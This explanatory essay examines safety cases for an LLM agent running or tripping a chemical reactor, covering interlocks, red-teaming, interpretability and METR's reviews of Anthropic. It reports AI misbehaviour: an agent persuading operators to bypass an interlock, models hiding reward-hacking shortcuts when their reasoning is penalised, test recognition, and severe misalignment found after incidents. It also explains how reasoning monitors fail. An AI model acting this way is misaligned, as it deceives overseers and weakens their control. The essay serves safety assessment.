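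SACE, also from York, has eight stages and covers the whole system in its environment. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes how the case for the machine-learning component becomes part of this larger case. For the reactor, engineers would define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, and show what happens when the plant leaves that context. SACE suits an agent better than AMLAS because the reactor's safety depends more on the interlock and the operators than on the model.

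No one seems to have published a complete safety case for an LLM agent using either York method, although York researchers are working towards one. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a whole-system argument that also covers general-purpose models. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) builds on it for companies that put closed-source models into safety-critical products, and warns that methods designed for a specific context cannot always handle such models. The closest worked example may be *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which offers argument templates based on SimLingo, a driving model that combines vision, language and action.

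### The reactor agent behind an interlock

Suppose the agent runs the batch and a conventional SIL 2 interlock can shut the feed valve. The main claim is that overfeeding bursts the vessel at most once in 100,000 years. With the earlier figures, the argument is

0.5 overfeeds a year × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00001 bursts a year,

where 0.002 is the interlock's failure probability and 0.01 is the relief valve's. The table lists the claims behind this calculation.

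| Claim | Evidence | Who could produce it | Does it exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard analysis covers every way the agent can overfeed the vessel | List of tools, STPA, heat calculations | Owner's process engineers | The methods do; the analysis is specific to the plant |
| The agent causes at most 0.5 dangerous overfeeds a year | About 2,200 simulated batches without one | Owner | No, but a good simulator could supply it |
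| The interlock's hardware works when needed | Certificates, failure calculation, regular tests | Equipment makers and owner | Yes, for ordinary products |
| The interlock's logic covers every kind of overfeed | Check of every combination of conditions | Safety engineers | No, but it is ordinary engineering work |
| The agent cannot weaken the interlock | Wiring inspection, access tests, bypass log | Owner and assessor | For wiring, yes; for persuasion, only in part |
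| The relief valve opens 99 times in 100 | Sizing calculation, inspection records | Valve maker and owner | Yes |
| The claims stay true after changes | Frozen model, or new tests after each change | Owner, plus the supplier of a hosted model | Only for a frozen copy |

None of these claims requires anyone to know how the model reaches a decision, so the case can close once the owner has done the work, except for four gaps:

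- The simulated batches may be easier than real ones, which would make 0.5 too low.
- The interlock may act on a wrong estimate of the unreacted feed.
- The agent may persuade an operator to bypass the interlock.
- The supplier of a hosted model may change it without notice.

The owner can put a limit on the persuasion gap. Suppose hardware failures use up 0.001 of the interlock's 0.002, and the owner splits the rest equally between gaps in the logic and time spent bypassed. The interlock may then be out of action for

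0.0005 × 8,760 hours = 4.4 hours a year.

A log of the bypass key would show whether the plant stays within this limit. But the calculation assumes that an overfeed is no more likely during a bypass than at other times, and a mistaken agent could cause both at once. It would be safer to wire the key so that turning it also shuts the feed valve. Staff could then test the interlock but could not run a batch without it.

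The other three gaps need continued attention after approval. Mirto and colleagues argue that developers must keep renewing the evidence for an agent because its memory, updates and working environment can change its behaviour. Here the owner can count dangerous overfeeds. More than one in the first two years would be a reason to investigate, though it would not prove that the 0.5 figure is wrong.

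### The reactor agent as the trip

Now suppose that the agent is the trip, and a conventional controller and the operators run the batch. They cause 0.5 dangerous overfeeds a year, so the agent may still miss only one in 500. (If it also ran the batch, its failures in the two roles would not be independent, and the multiplication would not be valid.)

| Claim | Evidence | Who could produce it | Does it exist now? |
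|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement is clear: shut the valve above 8 bar | Written specification | Owner | It is easy to write |
| The sensors and valve work when needed | Certificates and failure calculation | Equipment makers | Yes |
| A command always arrives in time | Dedicated hardware, token limit, fallback code | Engineering company | No, but it is achievable |
| The code around the model meets Part 3 | Reviews, static analysis, coverage | Engineering company | No, but it is achievable |
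| The model's weights carry out the requirement | Design specification, review, traceability | Nobody | No |
| The agent misses fewer than one in 500 simulated emergencies | 1,500 new emergencies without a miss | Owner or assessor | No, but it is achievable |
| The agent does as well in real emergencies | Proof that the simulated ones represent them | Nobody at present | No |

The developer could argue for the agent's safety from how it was built or from how it performed in tests. The first argument fails because there is no design to compare the weights with. Testing can establish that the agent is good enough in simulated emergencies, but not that it will be good enough in real ones.

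This last step needs more evidence than one reactor could supply. Suppose a share u of real emergencies is unlike anything in the simulator. Nothing is known about how the agent handles those, so a cautious assessor assumes it misses them all. Even if the agent never misses a familiar emergency, u must then be below one in 500. By the rule of three, showing this takes 1,500 real emergencies, all similar to the simulated ones. At 0.5 emergencies a year, one reactor would need 3,000 years.

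The developers of a conventional pressure trip can't list every cause of an overfeed either, but its program reads only the pressure, and an engineer can see from the code that nothing else affects whether it trips. An unfamiliar cause therefore makes no difference as long as the pressure rises and the sensor works. With the agent, any part of the context might affect the decision.

### Newer kinds of evidence

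Completing the safety case for using the agent as the trip would require new evidence that explains what the weights do or justifies applying results from simulated emergencies to real ones.

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its output. One of their tools, the attribution graph, traces which internal features contributed to a particular answer. In mid-2025, these graphs worked on several models but could explain only a minority of prompts, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*. A graph of the model's response to one emergency also does not establish how it would handle another.

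Interpretability could still provide good defeaters. If a graph suggested that the agent relied on the date in the log, engineers could change the date and see whether the command changed. Al-Refai and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations that people can test from those that only justify an outcome afterwards. One confirmed dependence on the date would be enough to reject the agent, but accepting it would require more evidence than a failure to find one.

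A common formal verification method for proving that a small network never gives a forbidden output is to calculate lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2x − y, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 1 and 4. The method is sound, but the ranges quickly become too wide. Two values that always rise together may nearly cancel out in the next layer, but the simple method includes the case where one is at its highest while the other is at its lowest. Better solvers track some of these links, which takes a lot of computation.

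Formal verification is better suited to the code around a language model than to the model itself, because the ranges of possible values would become too wide over the model's many layers to prove anything useful. Al-Refai and colleagues found little use of formal verification for agents in any of the four engineering fields they surveyed.

**Red-teaming.** A successful attack is strong evidence against a claim. An unsuccessful attempt is only as informative as the team was likely to find a fault. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a dangerous fault, and the red team would find such a fault 80% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

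(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%.

Engineers could estimate the 80% by planting known faults, but a real fault may be harder to find than a planted one. After cybersecurity incidents involving misaligned behaviour, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged in September 2026 that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us" that such severe misalignment was present. It has since added tests aimed at that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests should help catch the same problem again, but they provide little evidence about different ones.

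A monitor that reads a reasoning model's intermediate steps could block an agent that writes "I will ignore the pressure reading". People can read this evidence too, but it is useful only if the written steps reveal what the model is going to do.

Training can weaken that link. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shortcut language in the reasoning fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that read only the reasoning could therefore have caught at most 89% of shortcuts at the start of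 the run and 64% at the end.

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. A cleaner record of reasoning can accompany worse behaviour. An assessor would therefore have to know whether training had penalised the reasoning, and only the supplier can tell them.

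Researchers have also trained models to admit when they take shortcuts. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports a method that reduced undetected exploitation from 88% to 6%, which is still far above one in 500. It also reports that monitoring works well when a task requires several steps of reasoning. Shutting a valve when pressure is high requires hardly any reasoning, so the agent could make the wrong decision without writing anything revealing. Written reasoning is more useful for the guarded agent, where it could show engineers that the agent has misunderstood a recipe.

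None of the four justifies relying on the agent in real emergencies. They are more useful for finding reasons to reject it, and the owner should use them for that.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A public inquiry found that those who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had missed the hazard.

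Feakins and colleagues discuss two related objections from AI researchers. Greenblatt argues that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one convincing case and can then stop testing.

Feakins and colleagues reply that both are describing bad safety cases, which safety engineers call "paper safety". A proper case starts with the hazard analysis, influences the design, and continues until the system is retired. They think AI developers have invited the criticism by waiting until the end of development to write cases, which mostly argue that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and tests are only part of the argument for their safety.

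This reply is right about what a safety case should be, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the reactor's owner still wants to conclude that the system is safe and has paid for the simulator. Another suggestion is to have someone write an opposing "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the risk case's inventors meant it to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. That history is not a strong reason against trying a risk case on an agent, particularly if the assessor chooses who writes it.

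Defeaters are the more established remedy, but experts disagree about them. Rohlinger and colleagues report that agreement between the two reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When scoring why the cruise-control defeaters mattered, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75, about as many as chance would produce. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether a given doubt is serious enough to stop the reactor from being certified.

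### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside assessment is another remedy for the bias, and AI companies have begun to try it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles an assurance case. Its section on misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) has eight main claims. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that misalignment that is severe, pervasive and unknown is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

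Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

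An assessor can thus accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. METR had done much the same with an earlier Anthropic report, from February, on the risks of AI that automates research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the reactor, an assessor who thinks the agent would probably work as the trip should still refuse to certify it until the safety case supports that belief.

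Even a flawless report of this kind would cover only what *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls "upstream" safety, which concerns a model's general dangers, such as evading human control. A model that poses no risk of catastrophe could still misread an instruction such as "hold the feed".

### What an assessor would have to know and see

For a SIL 2 system, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires the assessor to be at least an independent person, and favours an independent department when the design or technology is new, as it is with an LLM agent. At SIL 4, the assessor must come from an independent organisation.

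Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, though an outside organisation, is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges contrasts this with the stricter rules for company auditors, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last objection is the strongest, because certification bodies, though paid by the companies they assess, can refuse a certificate that the customer needs.

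No single person is likely to know enough to assess the agent. The assessment would need a team that includes a functional safety engineer, a chemist who understands the reaction, someone who can tell whether 1,500 tests are really independent, and someone who has built LLM agents and knows how prompts, notes and server settings affect them. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that assurance cases can run to several hundred pages and that people still do most of the reviewing by hand, so reading the agent's case could take much longer than the few days of an ordinary assessment. A language model could help find inconsistencies, but it might miss the same faults the agent does.

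The access needed depends on the agent's role. To assess the agent as the trip, the team would need:

- the exact weights and serving software, or a way to confirm that they have not changed
- the prompt, tools, notes and complete logs, including failed tests
- the ability to run new emergencies that the developers have not seen
- the supplier's records of training, including whether it penalised written reasoning
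- the right to publish or report an unfavourable finding

METR's experience suggests that the amount of access matters. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. Anthropic also shared extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that the company has no veto over their published risk analysis.

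A supplier is unlikely to give the assessor of one chemical plant that much access. A certification body could examine the model once on behalf of many plants, but each plant would still need its own tests and safety argument. For the guarded agent, the assessor needs much less from the supplier, mainly a reliable way to tell when the model has changed, and can find the rest of the evidence at the plant.
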